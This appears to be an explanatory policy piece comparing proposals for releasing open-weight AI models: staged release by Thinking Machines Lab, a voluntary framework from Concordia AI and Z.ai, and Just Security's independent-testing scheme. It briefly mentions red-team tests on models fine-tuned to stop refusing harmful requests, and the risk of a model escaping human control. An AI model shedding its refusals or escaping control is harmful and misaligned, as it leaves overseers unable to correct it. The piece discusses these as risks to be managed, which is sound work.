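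*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by the American developer Thinking Machines Lab, proposes releasing models in stages. A developer would first offer a model as a service to a small group, then open the service to everyone under monitoring, and publish the weights only if evidence from the earlier stages supported it. Security teams could repair weaknesses in the meantime. Before publishing its own Inkling models, Thinking Machines had four outside organisations test them, and it also trained versions that no longer refused harmful requests. It found no danger beyond that of existing open models.

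Most users of K3 would lose fairly little under staged release, since they use the model through a service anyway, but researchers who need the weights would lose more. The company also suggests a stage in which customers can fine-tune a model on the developer's machines, as its own product, Tinker, lets them do. It hasn't yet said what evidence would justify moving from one stage to the next, and a government would have to decide that before making the scheme compulsory.

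In their framework, Concordia AI and Z.ai also ask for early caution, but only from developers of models near the frontier, to avoid burdening everyone else. They leave out the risk that a model escapes human control, because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases it. Amodei disagrees and lists serious misalignment among the risks that may be greater with open models. The framework is voluntary, so Z.ai itself decides whether its next model is safe enough to publish.

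Just Security's alternative is to let a model onto the American market only if it passes independent tests. That would give Moonshot a reason to cooperate, because if its model failed, large American hosts wouldn't risk selling it and Moonshot would lose its share of their revenue. A developer of small models that earns nothing from hosts would have much less to lose. Amodei thinks tests would have to be global to be effective, and that China might agree to limited cooperation on biological weapons because they endanger it as much as anyone else.
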